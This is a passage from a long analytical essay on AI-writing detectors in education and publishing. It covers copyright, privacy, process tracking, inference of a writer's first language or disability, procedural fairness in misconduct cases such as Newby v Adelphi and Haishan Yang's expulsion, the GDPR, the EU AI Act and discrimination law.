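- **Amount copied:** Turnitin copied whole papers, but only to compare them with others.
- **Effect on the market:** The archive did not offer readers a substitute for the papers.

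The reasoning applies well to an AI scan that leaves no lasting copy. The detector examines the essay for a purpose other than reading, and keeps its copy for less time than Turnitin did. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court put more weight on whether a new use shares the original's purpose. That should not hurt the vendor much, because checking where an essay came from is very different from reading it.

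The precedent gives less support for keeping the essay, because a detector can score an essay without storing any, whereas a plagiarism checker needs old papers to compare with new ones. A vendor would need another reason to keep essays, such as training its detector. It could argue that this training also helps to expose misconduct and doesn't compete with the student's essay. The argument would be weaker for training a writing assistant, which produces new prose. Pangram relies on outside datasets, which suggests that vendors can build detectors without students' work, although fair use does not require a vendor to show that it had no alternative.

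The decision binds federal trial courts only in the Fourth Circuit, which includes Ostovitz's home state of Maryland. Fair use is also a defence only to copyright claims, so it would not excuse a school that violated FERPA or a reviewer who broke a promise of confidentiality. Other countries have their own copyright rules, and Langara College in Canada warns its staff that using Turnitin without students' consent is a copyright risk.

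### University rules and the case for contracts

Some universities forbid staff to upload student work to tools the university has not licensed. The University of Texas at Austin's *AI Detection Software Guidance* requires a university contract or purchase order that keeps student work out of the vendor's training data. Instructors may not buy a detector with a personal credit card, and those who do may be personally liable for damages. The university warns that uploading even anonymized work may infringe the student's copyright, but it describes a FERPA risk only for work that contains identifiable information.

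The University of Minnesota has no licensed detector, so instructors need a student's explicit written consent before sharing the student's work with a detector. The university's *What Faculty Should Know About GenAI Detectors* states that entering student work into these tools violates student privacy. That describes FERPA too broadly, but it is a reasonable warning to staff who have no contract to rely on.

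Quinnipiac University describes the law more accurately. It warns that uploading student work without written consent "can" violate FERPA, and it makes an exception for contractors under the institution's control. But it also tells staff that both free and paid detectors use student data "to grow their systems", which conflicts with Pangram's stated terms.

Defenders of detectors argue that a good contract solves these problems, and they are largely right about storage, training and FERPA. The Texas and Quinnipiac rules allow for contracts, and vendors already offer terms that rule out training or storage. A university that signs such terms has answered most of the privacy objection to scanning ordinary coursework. That doesn't help a student whose teacher, like Ostovitz's, uses a detector for which the district has no contract.

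Deleting everything immediately can also harm the writer. An accused student may need the exact text the teacher scanned, the score and the detector's version to challenge the result. The school can keep these in its own records while the vendor keeps nothing.

A school could avoid sending essays to a vendor by running a publicly available detector, such as Binoculars, on its own computers. No vendor could then store the essays or train on them, but the school would have to test the detector on its own students' writing because error rates vary widely among free detectors.

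## Monitoring how people write

A school can put its students under surveillance even if it runs a detector on its own computers and sends no essays to a vendor. Surveillance means systematically watching people to find out how they behave. Unlike a single check, it is continuous, covers people whom nobody suspects, and affects what they do even when it finds nothing.

By this definition, a teacher who scans one odd-looking essay is only checking it. Semafor's scan of a month of newspaper columns was also a check, though a large one. Grady, the Ohio teacher who puts every essay through GPTZero, comes closer to surveillance, because students who know about it can expect a scan each time they write. A Substack writer cannot know whether any reader will scan a given post, and may write every post as if someone will.

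Some software checks text while the writer is still working on it. GPTZero's *AI Detection & Writing Tools for Google Docs* advertises live checks, and TechSpot's *Students are learning to write for AI detectors, not for humans* describes a checker that came installed on a school-issued laptop. Such a checker is a writing aid if a student installs it for herself, but surveillance if her school installs it and can see the results.

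Teachers already read everything their students hand in, and few people would call that surveillance. They read an essay to judge it, which is what the student wrote it for, but the purpose of a scan is to find evidence of how she wrote it. Some surveillance is also easy to accept, such as an exam supervisor watching everyone for a few hours, but routine scanning of coursework can last for years.

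### Whether scanning changes how people write

Deployers often want to change behaviour. Announcing a scan, for example, may discourage students from submitting machine-written work. In autumn 2025, Pangram labelled 21 of 50 sampled responses from Reagle's students as AI or mixed. The next term he told students that he was scanning every response, and gave zeros for AI writing. The figure fell to 3 of 50. The drop is too large to be explained by chance, but he had no comparison class without the warning. It is also unclear whether students went back to writing their own responses or learned to disguise AI writing.

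Plagiarism software seems to have a similar effect. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) cites a study in which plagiarism among medical students fell from 21% to 2% after the introduction of such software along with penalties. In another study, a warning about Turnitin cut plagiarism from 20.5% to 16.2%. But students know they can avoid a plagiarism match by not copying, while they don't know what triggers an AI detector, so honest writers can only guess which of their habits look suspicious.

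Tabach also tested the effect of a warning about AI detection. Twenty-one people wrote short opinion pieces on remote work with a chatbot available, and 12 of them saw a notice that a detector would analyse their text. The warned writers spent longer on each piece (a median of 668 seconds, against 560 for the others) and exchanged slightly more messages with the chatbot. Their finished texts did not differ measurably from the others' in features such as sentence length, contractions or the amount copied from the chatbot. Most writers in both groups had pasted the chatbot's output almost word for word.

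Tabach then showed 251 judges pairs of texts, one from each group, and asked which one a human had written. They chose the warned writer's text in 54.1% of 1,999 comparisons. Tabach calls this significant, but the calculation treats the comparisons as independent when they all drew on the same 41 texts. Without one warned writer who never used the chatbot, the figure falls to 52.1%, which chance could explain. The experiment therefore provides weak evidence that warnings make people take more time, and no good evidence that warnings make them roughen their prose. But the writers had nothing to lose from a high score, and a student with a grade at stake might react more strongly.

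In a larger study of the fear of false flags, YouGov surveyed 2,373 UK students for Studiosity, a student-support company whose report urges universities to reconsider detectors. According to Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (2026), 75% of those who used AI reported stress about being wrongly flagged. Among all the students, 52% named being falsely accused of cheating as a source of stress. These figures don't show whether the worry changed how students write.

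Most of the evidence that people change their prose comes from individual stories. McGraw, the ghostwriter who believes she lost a job over a flag, told NPR that she now avoids certain words and misses her em dash. She sometimes leaves out commas, hoping the inconsistency will look human. Brittany Carr, a student at Liberty University, ran all her work through Grammarly's detector and changed whatever it highlighted. "I'm writing just so that I don't flag those AI detectors," she said in NBC News' *To avoid accusations of AI cheating, college students are turning to AI*. The student with the school laptop cut an essay's score from 18% to zero by replacing "devoid" with "without".

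Some students give up writing tools. West's *‘This is literally my biggest fear’* (2024) reports on a student who deleted Grammarly after Turnitin flagged her paper. EdSurge's *Can Using a Grammar Checker Set Off AI-Detection Software?* (2024) quotes a university email telling students to "use caution" with such tools. Techdirt (2026) describes a student who instead took out several AI subscriptions after a false accusation, studied how detection works and decided not to tell other professors.

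These stories show that some writers change their habits, but not how many do. Their writing may still be flagged after these changes, since a good detector does not rely on a single word or em dash.

### The burden of proving authorship

Other writers collect evidence of how they work. Leigh Burrell, a student at the University of Houston-Downtown, got a zero on an assignment worth 15% of her final grade because her professor believed a chatbot had written it. The Star's *A new headache for honest students* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times story, reports that students are recording their screens for hours while they do homework to defend themselves against such accusations.

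A finished essay rarely proves who wrote it, so a student wrongly suspected of using AI must either remain under suspicion or hand over a record of how she wrote it, which may reveal far more about her than the essay does.

Drafts and notes may not clear a writer accused of using AI. Friedman (2026), in *Early Drafts and Process Notes Prove Little to Nothing*, describes a novelist whose agent dropped her after a UK publisher ran her manuscript through Pangram. She had produced 11 drafts, character notes and plotting plans. Drafts may have counted against another novelist, Thélyson Orélien, whose Canadian publisher dropped him after finding evidence of AI use in early versions of his book. Friedman argues that such material proves little, because a writer can give notes and drafts to a chatbot and have it repair the plot or finish the manuscript. She advises writers not to go out of their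 way to create such a record.

Friedman is right that drafts cannot prove whether a writer used AI, but they can still be useful evidence. Suppose that 70% of honest writers and 20% of those who used AI can produce a convincing record of their drafts, and that a teacher initially thinks a writer is equally likely to be in either group. A convincing record raises the chance that the writer is honest from 50% to 78%, and the lack of one lowers it to 27%.

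Suppose AI users get better at faking records and 60% of them succeed. A convincing record then raises the chance that a writer is honest only to 54%, while the lack of one still lowers it to 43%. Honest writers would still have to record themselves to avoid suspicion, although the recordings would do little to clear them.

### What process-tracking products record

Process tracking means recording how a writer produces a text, for example through keystrokes, pastes or draft history. The table draws on Grammarly's *About Authorship*, GPTZero's *Writing Replay Anywhere FAQ*, and two Turnitin guides to its product Clarity, one for instructors and one for students (*Reviewing your Clarity submission and Writing Report*).

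| Product | What it records | Who can see it | How long the company keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammarly Authorship | Typed, deleted and pasted text, the names of sources, and prompts to AI tools | The writer and anyone with whom she shares the report | Up to 24 hours after she opens a report, or up to 12 months if she shares it |
| GPTZero Writing Replay | Insertions, deletions and pastes, with the page's title and web address | The writer, anyone with whom she shares the link, and GPTZero staff in limited cases | Until she deletes it, or 30 days if she was not signed in |
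| Turnitin Clarity | Insertions, deletions and pastes, active writing time, writing sessions, and chats with Clarity's AI assistant | The instructor, and the student if the instructor allows it | Not stated in the guides |

The products also differ in when the data leave the writer's computer. Grammarly keeps the data on her device until she opens a report. GPTZero uploads each batch of edits a few seconds after she stops typing, and continues recording on supported sites until she turns it off.

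Many writers already have a record of this kind. According to GPTZero, the revision history in Google Docs stores every keystroke, and a browser extension from 2014 called Draftback can replay it. Anyone with editing access to a document can open its version history, so a student who gives someone editing access to an essay may also be sharing its earlier drafts.

These records can include things the writer decided not to say. If a student types a paragraph about her parents' divorce and then deletes it, the replay still contains it. Grammarly lets her leave the replay out of a shared report. In Clarity, the instructor's playback shows deleted words with a line through them.

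### Whether tracking is better than a score

Defenders of tracking say writers can choose whether to use it. Grammarly's tool is off by default in Google Docs and Word, and Grammarly says users can turn it off at any time and preview a report before sharing it. This is a good answer for a freelance writer who wants a record to protect herself.

Students have little choice about being monitored when a teacher requires a record of their writing process. St. John's University's *What is Grammarly Authorship LTI in Canvas?* describes a version that "monitors a student's writing activity" and can submit its report automatically with the assignment. At the University of Hong Kong, students given a Turnitin Clarity assignment must write in its online editor, according to HKU's *Student Writing Assignments in Turnitin Clarity*. UCLA explored Clarity on an opt-in basis in early 2026, but UCLA's *Turnitin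 Clarity Enhancement* lets instructors, not students, make that choice. A school that requires tracking for every assignment monitors its students more closely than one that scans only finished essays.

A better argument for tracking is that people can inspect the evidence. A teacher and a student can watch a paragraph being written and discuss it, which they cannot do with a detector's percentage. Karr and colleagues recommend that detectors, if used at all, be one input to a review that includes drafts, revision histories and the author's explanation. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) argues that keystroke logs or video of the writing session can strengthen or clarify the evidence from a detector.

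But Clarity also interprets the record for the teacher. It flags an essay if the student wrote unusually fast, revised little or took much less time than classmates, or if pasted words make up more than 50% of the final count. If the school has Turnitin's AI detector, Clarity also applies it to pasted blocks of 300 words or more. Turnitin does not say in its guide how often honest writers trigger these flags. A busy teacher could read the flags without watching the replay, and the student may not be able to see either.

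Tracking may also be fairer than a detector score to people whose prose is predictable, because most of the record does not depend on style. A second-language student who spends four hours writing an essay in simple sentences can use the record to show that she did. Tracking instead disadvantages people who do not compose at a keyboard.

A student who writes a 1,200-word essay by hand and then types it up could trigger Clarity's flags for fast writing and minimal revision. Adults composing original text produce about 19 words a minute, according to research that Tabach cites, so composing the essay on screen would take about an hour. Copying it from paper at 40 words a minute would take half an hour and involve few changes. The replay would look much like that of a student typing out a chatbot's essay from a phone, and Grammarly would correctly label both essays as typed by a human. The handwritten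 pages would be better evidence, but the software doesn't have access to them.

A student who dictates into a separate program and pastes the result into Clarity would trigger its flags for pasted text. In Google Docs, Grammarly would mark the same text as copied from an unknown source. Dictating straight into the document might avoid this, depending on how the software inserts the words. Word-prediction software, which some disabled writers rely on, inserts whole words at once and could also make the typing look unusual. Turnitin's guide doesn't mention dictation or word prediction. To explain the record of her writing, a student might have to tell her teacher about a disability she would otherwise have kept private.

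Changing computers can also leave gaps in the record. Grammarly stores its data on one device, so if a student starts an essay at home and continues it in a library, the report from the library computer marks everything she wrote at home as "Unknown". A detailed record of gradual drafting can support a writer's account, but a sparse or incomplete one is weak evidence against her because it has many possible innocent causes.

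### Style profiles

Schools can also compare an essay with a style profile, which software builds from the writing habits in the student's earlier work. *Human-AI Collaboration or Academic Misconduct?* (2025) argues that this method is fairer to second-language writers because it focuses on the student's own writing instead of on language models. The paper proposes using the profiles to support students' development rather than to punish them.

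This partly answers Garland's objection that an assessor does not know how a particular student writes. But education is supposed to change how students write. A student who spends a summer improving her English may fit her old profile less well, and so may one who changes her style to avoid flags, as McGraw did. The school also has to keep students' earlier work to build the profiles, and it could use the same profiles to look for the author of an anonymous course evaluation.

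### Guessing a writer's first language or disability

Writing can reveal facts about a person that have nothing to do with whether she used AI. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities*, identified the first languages of people writing in English. They gave a language model a sentence stating that a learner with a certain first language had written the text that followed, and then calculated how probable the model found the essay:

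score(language) = Σ log p(token | that sentence and all earlier tokens)

They repeated this for nine languages and chose the one with the highest score. Their larger model chose correctly for 96% of 900 TOEFL essays and for 92% of 450 essays averaging 193 words from another collection. Random guessing would be right 11% of the time. Computing for the experiments cost about $19.

The model may have seen the TOEFL essays in training, but the second collection was not public when the developers released the model. The task was also easier than an open-ended one, since every writer was a learner with one of nine known first languages. The researchers masked names, places and nationalities before the test. Uluslu, Kew and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition*, found that language models often rely on such clues and on cultural stereotypes,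 and that telling them not to doesn't reliably stop them.

Detectors that use token statistics calculate the same kind of word probabilities, so a company that stores essays and runs such a detector would need little extra technology to guess students' first languages.

Even fluent writing can carry traces of the writer's first language. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained classifiers to sort research abstracts into eight language groups, including American and British English. The better classifier was right for 73% of abstracts from 2015 or earlier and 63% of those from 2023 to 2025, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Most of the decline came before ChatGPT. The researchers inferred each author's language from names and affiliations, so some labels may be wrong. Having a language model rewrite the abstracts made the groups harder to tell apart. Second-language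 writers could therefore use AI to hide their background, but a detector might then flag their writing.

Researchers have also tried to infer disability. In *Addendum*, Jaiswal, Shah and colleagues (2024) describe training a model on about 6.5 million tweets to recognize people who used the hashtag #ActuallyAutistic. It classified single tweets with 73% accuracy. They hoped to make autism screening cheaper, but they did not get explicit consent from the people whose tweets they used. They deleted the data and the models, and warned that others could use such a model in college admissions, hiring, medical insurance or government surveillance.

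A model this inaccurate could still do harm. Suppose a college used it on applicants, 2% of whom were autistic, and it was right 73% of the time for autistic and non-autistic applicants alike. Only about 5% of the applicants it labelled autistic would be autistic, and the college might not tell any of the others that it had labelled them.

*Ethics of the Use of Social Media as Training Data* distinguishes two kinds of consent. The community a model is meant to serve should have a say in whether anyone builds it, and each person should agree to the use of her own data. A student who lets her school check an essay for AI has given neither kind of consent. GPTZero states that it does not "label" or "categorize" students. A school could ask any vendor to promise in its contract not to infer students' first language, health or disability from their writing.

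## What an accused writer is owed

A school can follow every privacy rule and still treat an accused writer unfairly. Procedural fairness concerns how people reach a decision, not whether the decision is right. It matters partly because people who hear both sides make fewer mistakes. A person facing a penalty is also entitled to answer the accusation, even if her answer doesn't change the decision.

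| Part of a fair procedure | What the writer is owed | What a detector score can and cannot supply |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A statement of the rule she may have broken and the grounds for suspicion | A ground for suspicion, but no indication of which rule she broke |
| Access to the evidence | Everything the decision-maker will rely on | A number and perhaps highlighted passages, but no source to check |
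| A chance to answer | Time to prepare, and someone who considers her reply | Little that she can rebut except by denying it |
| An impartial decision | A decision-maker with no stake in the result | A verdict from software that doesn't know her, though its errors may still fall unevenly |
| Reasons | An explanation of why the evidence outweighed her reply, and why this penalty | One item of evidence, which a person still has to weigh |
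| Appeal | A fresh look by someone else | Usually the same score again, if the same version scans the same text |

The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA) reviews students' complaints against universities in England and Wales. The OIA's *Casework note* on AI tells universities to give an accused student the allegation in writing, along with all the relevant evidence, including any detector report. The panel should also give reasons for its finding and explain why a lesser penalty would not be enough.

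### Burden and standard of proof

The OIA puts the burden of proof on the university, so a student does not have to disprove the allegation. The standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, which means the university must show that misconduct is more likely than not. American universities call this standard a preponderance of the evidence.

Telling a student to "prove you wrote it" reverses the burden of proof. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the student then loses a case that the university would otherwise have to drop. A University of Melbourne student told the student union, UMSU, that their hearing lasted around five minutes and that the only question was whether there was any reason their writing "might have come up as AI generated". In effect, the student had to explain the behaviour of software that neither side could inspect. The university dropped the allegation a week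 later.

The OIA encourages universities to ask for notes and earlier drafts, because the student knows how she wrote the essay and the university doesn't. The request shifts the burden of proof onto the student only if the university treats missing drafts as proof of misconduct, and many honest writers keep none.

Whether a detector's flag meets the standard of proof without further evidence depends on how many other students use language models. In the earlier example of a school where language models wrote 5% of the essays, 83% of flags were right, which is well above half. With the same detector, only 48% of flags would be right if language models wrote 1% of the essays. If a flag were enough on its own, the same essay with the same score would therefore count as proven misconduct in one class and not in another.

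The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen described a similar problem in 1977. If 1,000 people watch a rodeo and only 499 have paid, any given spectator is 50.1% likely to have sneaked in. Yet few people think the organizer should win a lawsuit against a spectator chosen at random. A detector's flag is better evidence, because a good detector probably wouldn't have flagged a student's essay if she had written it herself. That reasoning fails if her natural style triggers the detector. A panel can find out whether a student writes this way only by looking at her other work.

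The right standard may also depend on the penalty. Suppose that punishing an innocent student is k times as bad as letting a guilty one go, and that p is the probability of misconduct. Punishing her does less expected harm than letting her go only if

p > k / (k + 1)

The balance of probabilities treats a wrongful punishment and a missed case as equally bad (k = 1). If wrongful expulsion is nine times as bad as a missed case, a panel should expel only when it is more than 90% sure that the student broke the rules. Under a stricter standard, more students who broke the rules escape punishment, since confessions are uncommon. The OIA's note mentions only the balance of probabilities, but it encourages universities to teach rather than punish after a minor or first offence, which makes mistakes less harmful.

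### Orion Newby and Adelphi University

Orion Newby, an autistic first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, submitted an essay for a world civilization course in November 2024. A tutor from the university's support programme had helped him. Turnitin gave the essay an AI score of 100%, and his professor graded it zero and reported him. Newby denied using AI to write it, although the professor wrote in the report that he had acknowledged using Grammarly. His parents ran the essay through Grammarly's detector and ZeroGPT, and by Newby's account both returned a 0% chance of AI writing.

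The university's academic integrity officer found Newby responsible and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. Newby appealed, and the same officer rejected the appeal two days later. His parents hired a lawyer after learning that a second offence could lead to expulsion, according to CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*.

In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), decided on 28 January 2026, a New York trial court annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to remove it from his record. The judge found several faults:

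- The professor had emailed Newby that he expected the integrity office to make its own decision, and had encouraged him to contest the result. The judge held that this undermined the charge.
- Adelphi had not given Newby the adviser of his choice that its student code promised.
- The officer had not considered the results from the other two detectors.
- An appeal to the person who made the original decision was not a meaningful appeal.

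The first point is debatable, because the email criticizes the procedure more clearly than it withdraws the accusation. The email does show that the professor expected someone else to weigh the evidence. The other three would be faults in any disciplinary case, with or without a detector.

Contrary to a CBS News report, the court did not find that Newby wrote without AI, and it did not rule on Turnitin's accuracy. Marber held that the officer had to consider the results from the parents' two detectors, not that those results were right. How much they helped Newby would depend on how often the detectors label machine-written essays as human. New York courts reviewing discipline at a private university ask only whether it acted arbitrarily or broke its own rules, so a university that promised its students less might have won on similar facts.

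### Haishan Yang and the University of Minnesota

The accusation against Haishan Yang was upheld. Yang, a third-year doctoral student in health economics at the University of Minnesota, took an eight-hour exam in August 2024 that banned AI tools. LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025) reports that the graders thought his answers differed from his earlier writing and contained ideas the course had not covered. They also put the exam questions to ChatGPT and found that its answers had examples nearly identical to his and some of the same wording.

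Yang denied the charge in a 35-page response. A five-member panel of faculty and students then held a hearing. An advocate represented him, and he could question witnesses. The panel unanimously found that he had more likely than not used AI, and the university expelled him. He also lost his student immigration status.

The panel received an AI-probability score despite Yang's objection, but did not rely on detection software. According to *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* (Brown, 2026), the panel relied on the graders' judgement, irrelevant sources, missing citations and Yang's inconsistent testimony. A federal court dismissed his lawsuit in October 2025 but left him free to refile it. The Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion on 2 February 2026, holding that he had received months of notice and a full hearing, and that substantial evidence supported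 the finding.

Some of this evidence is stronger than a detector score because both sides can examine it. An accused student can read the matching passages and argue that any competent answer would use the same example. But to judge how much the matches prove, a panel would need to know how often honest answers to the same questions also resemble ChatGPT's. The graders' general ability to recognize AI writing is weaker evidence, because teachers did poorly in the tests described earlier.

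Yang's advocate tried to generate new ChatGPT answers during the hearing to challenge the comparison, but the chair stopped him because the panel "does not create new evidence". The rule is reasonable if the accused has had time to run the same test beforehand. Yang had known about the comparison for months, although he complained that the university gave him a link to some of the AI-generated evidence only at the end of the hearing.

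The graders also had an earlier reason to suspect Yang. TechSpot reports that a year before the exam he handed in homework containing an instruction to rewrite the text "like a foreign student write but no ai". He said he had used AI only to check his English, and he received a warning. Some of his lawsuits were still open in February 2026. The State of Minnesota's *Haishan Yang vs. University of Minnesota* records a separate complaint in which he accused the university of putting false statements into the hearing record.

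### Australian Catholic University

In its 2024 staff guidance, *Turnitin enhanced similarity report*, Australian Catholic University told staff that Turnitin's AI indicator could not be the sole evidence for an allegation, and that the university's integrity team would dismiss any case without other signs of AI use.

*University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) reports that the university regularly relied on the detector's report alone, according to internal emails and documents obtained by Australia's ABC. The report on one paramedic student's essay marked 84% of it as AI-written. When he asked for further evidence, the university sent him the essay again without the highlighting. He supplied dozens of pages to show how he had worked, and the university eventually cleared him.

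Integrity officers also asked students for handwritten notes and internet search histories. A search history can reveal an illness or a job search, so some students had to give up a good deal of privacy to respond to a detector's percentage score. The university says it has ended the practice.

Delay also caused harm. Madeleine, a final-year nursing student, waited six months for the university to clear her. Her transcript read "results withheld" while she was applying for graduate jobs, and she believes this is partly why she didn't get one. Being investigated is distressing in itself. The University of Western Australia's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* reports on a survey of students at two universities.

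According to documents seen by the ABC, Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university calls these figures "substantially overstated". It says it dismissed about a quarter of all referrals after investigation, and immediately dismissed any case that rested only on Turnitin's detector. The number of innocent students is unknown, because some referrals may have been dismissed for lack of proof and some upheld wrongly. In March 2025 the university announced a pilot that switched off the AI indicator (*Turnitin AI indicator tool*, 2025). Bergin reports that the university has since abandoned the tool.

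### Complaints in England and Wales

In July 2025 the OIA published a set of anonymous case summaries, and five of them concern students accused of using AI.

| Student | Main evidence | Procedural fault | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic student | Detector report, comparison with other essays | Panel withheld some evidence, did not properly consider the student's planning notes and gave too few reasons | Complaint upheld; the university reconsidered and cleared the student |
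| International student who had used Grammarly | Turnitin, then an oral exam | University shared no evidence beforehand and did not ask how the student had worked | Complaint upheld; OIA recommended a fresh decision |
| International student with an outside tutor | Turnitin, then an oral exam | Panel misreported the student's answers and did not ask for drafts | Partly upheld; a separate finding of collusion stood |
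| Postgraduate | Turnitin, references to sources that did not exist | University did not show that it had considered the student's drafts and explanation | Settled; the university offered to reconsider |
| Dissertation student | The student's own admission, draft notes | None | Complaint rejected; the mark of zero stood |

None of these outcomes depended on a finding that the detector was wrong. In the first case, described in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct*, the OIA accepted that the panel had considered the essay itself and had not relied only on the software. But the student said that the same detector had already flagged another of their essays and that the university had accepted that essay as their own work. If that is right, the second flag deserved less weight, because a detector that wrongly flags a writer's natural style will tend to do so again.

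Oral exams are an imperfect test of authorship because a student can forget an essay she wrote or learn one that a chatbot wrote. The student who had used Grammarly said the long gap since submission had affected their recall. The OIA criticized the university for relying on the oral exam alone, since the exam tested knowledge of the subject but did not cover how the student wrote the assignment.

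In the third case the student, who was not a native English speaker, told the examiners they had looked up synonyms on Google. The panel treated this as a confession to translating and paraphrasing with AI. The OIA discovered the error by reading the transcript, which shows why universities should keep transcripts. The OIA also faulted the university for not considering whether Turnitin might be less reliable for non-native speakers.

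Aformeziem (2026) says in *Catching the wrong students* that a substantial body of research shows this. The evidence on Turnitin is more mixed, since the company's own test found no significant gap on texts of 300 words or more. The university was still at fault, because it never asked whether there was a gap.

References to non-existent sources are better evidence of AI use than a detector score, but they don't settle a case on their own. The postgraduate said they had recorded their references incorrectly, and supplied the correct sources along with earlier drafts. The university may have had good reasons to disbelieve this, but the OIA was concerned that the university had not given any.

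The dissertation student admitted during the oral exam that they had used AI, which they had not declared on the submission form. They complained that they got no credit for honesty. The OIA found the penalty proportionate, partly because an earlier misconduct case had made the student aware of the rules.

In a sixth complaint, an MBA student used a detector to argue that a marker's feedback was partly AI-generated. The university replied that markers work from a set template, and the OIA rejected the complaint.

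### Writers who never get a hearing

Freelance writers and job applicants have few of these protections. When a prospective client's scan flagged writing by McGraw, a ghostwriter, she had no one to appeal to. She replied that she had written the text herself, then let the matter drop because the job was minor, according to NPR. She was in some ways lucky, because the client paid for her samples and told her about the flags. Many others get a standard rejection and never learn that anyone scanned their work.

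Clarke, the editor of *Clarkesworld*, told NPR that "submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation". A private rejection protects a writer's reputation because it does not label her a cheat. But if the detector was wrong, she cannot correct the mistake, and she may send the same style of writing to another editor who uses the same detector. Clarke's rule is still sensible for unsolicited work, since an editor with thousands of submissions cannot hold a hearing on each and nobody has a right to be published.

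A writer is owed more when she could lose more than an opportunity. A publisher about to cancel a signed contract can show the author the report and wait for her reply. So can an agent about to drop a client over a scan, or a platform about to tell other people that a writer used AI. Even an employer choosing between finalists could send one email asking how a candidate wrote her letter. The Authors Guild warned that an author can lose both her contract and her reputation over a false positive, and she may not be able to recover either.

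### Automated decisions under European law

European data-protection law gives some accused writers rights that an employer or publisher might not offer voluntarily. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract with her, authorized by law, or based on her explicit consent. When an organization relies on a contract or consent, she can give her side, contest the result and demand that a human intervene.

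An employer whose software rejects every flagged cover letter is making an automated decision, while a teacher who reads the essay and talks to the student is not. It is harder to classify a teacher who formally makes the decision but gives zero to every essay the detector scores above 50%.

The EU's highest court considered a similar arrangement in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored people on how likely they were to repay their debts, and banks used the scores to decide on loans. SCHUFA argued that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into or end a contract. Otherwise the agency could say it only supplied a score, and the bank could not explain how the agency calculated it.

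The reasoning fits a detector score that a school or client follows almost automatically, but the ruling does not settle the matter, because a credit score predicts how a person will behave, while a detector classifies a text. A student could reply that exam answers are personal data under the *Nowak* ruling, and that Article 22 covers automated decisions of any kind. Responsibility may also differ. SCHUFA produced scores for its own business, but a detector vendor often acts on a school's instructions, in which case the duties would fall mainly on the school.

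In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court held that a person subject to such a decision can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles applied to her data, and that a complex formula is not enough. Deployers of detectors could find it difficult to give this explanation, since Pangram's chief executive has called his product essentially a black box.

The UK relaxed its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, but kept people's right to contest a significant automated decision and to obtain human intervention. While the act was still a bill, HCR Law advised schools to keep humans in charge and to create an appeals process for students who dispute a flag.

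### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" systems. In education, these include systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes or to detect prohibited behaviour by students "during tests". A detector sold for checking exam answers arguably belongs in the second group. The case is less clear for coursework, because an essay written at home is not obviously a test. A vendor could also claim an exemption for some tools that do not materially influence decisions, but this would be hard to sustain where teachers punish students based on a detector's score.

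The employment list is a better fit for detectors that screen applicants, since it covers systems intended to filter job applications or evaluate candidates.

If a detector is high-risk, its vendor must document and test its accuracy, and its deployer must assign trained people to oversee it. The deployer must also tell people that it is using the detector on them, and anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the detector's role in it. These duties would give notice and reasons to job applicants who now get neither. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

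### Discrimination law

Discrimination law distinguishes between treating people worse because of their group and applying the same practice to everyone when it harms one group more. American lawyers call the second disparate impact. A teacher who scans only foreign students' essays is treating those students differently, while one who scans every essay with a detector that wrongly flags second-language writers more often may be causing a disparate impact.

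American students can do little about disparate impact in court. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in federally funded education, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that individuals cannot sue under it over disparate impact alone. Federal agencies could still act, but an April 2025 executive order told them to give such cases low priority. A student who argued that a detector was biased against one sex would face a similar obstacle. Nixon Peabody's *Eighth Circuit reinforces limits on private Title IX claims* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court rejected a disparate-impact theory in a school sports case.

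Accused writers can still claim that they were treated differently. Yang filed a complaint with Minnesota's Department of Human Rights alleging discrimination based on his national origin, according to Best of SNO.

Job applicants have a stronger claim, because Title VII of the same act lets them sue an employer over disparate impact. Once an applicant shows a sufficient gap, the employer must prove that its practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. As a rule of thumb, regulators look for a group whose selection rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of native speakers and 4% of second-language writers, 99% and 96% pass, a ratio of 0.97. That is well above the 80% threshold, even though second-language writers are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged. At the 2023 study's rates of 5% and 61%, the ratio would be 0.41.

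These figures assume that everyone wrote their own letter and that the employer rejects every flagged one. The 80% rule is only a guide, and a court may accept a smaller gap as evidence of adverse impact if it is statistically significant. Title VII generally doesn't cover freelancers because it protects employees and job applicants.

British law is more useful to students. Under the Equality Act 2010, if a practice puts people of a particular race, nationality or disability at a particular disadvantage, the university must show that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Protecting honest qualifications is clearly legitimate, so the dispute would be about whether a more accurate detector or a different assessment could protect them with less harm. Universities must also make reasonable adjustments for disabled students. The autistic student in the OIA's first case said that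 anxiety, depression and a bereavement made attending a panel impossible, and an adjustment might be to put the panel's questions in writing.

### The order against Workado

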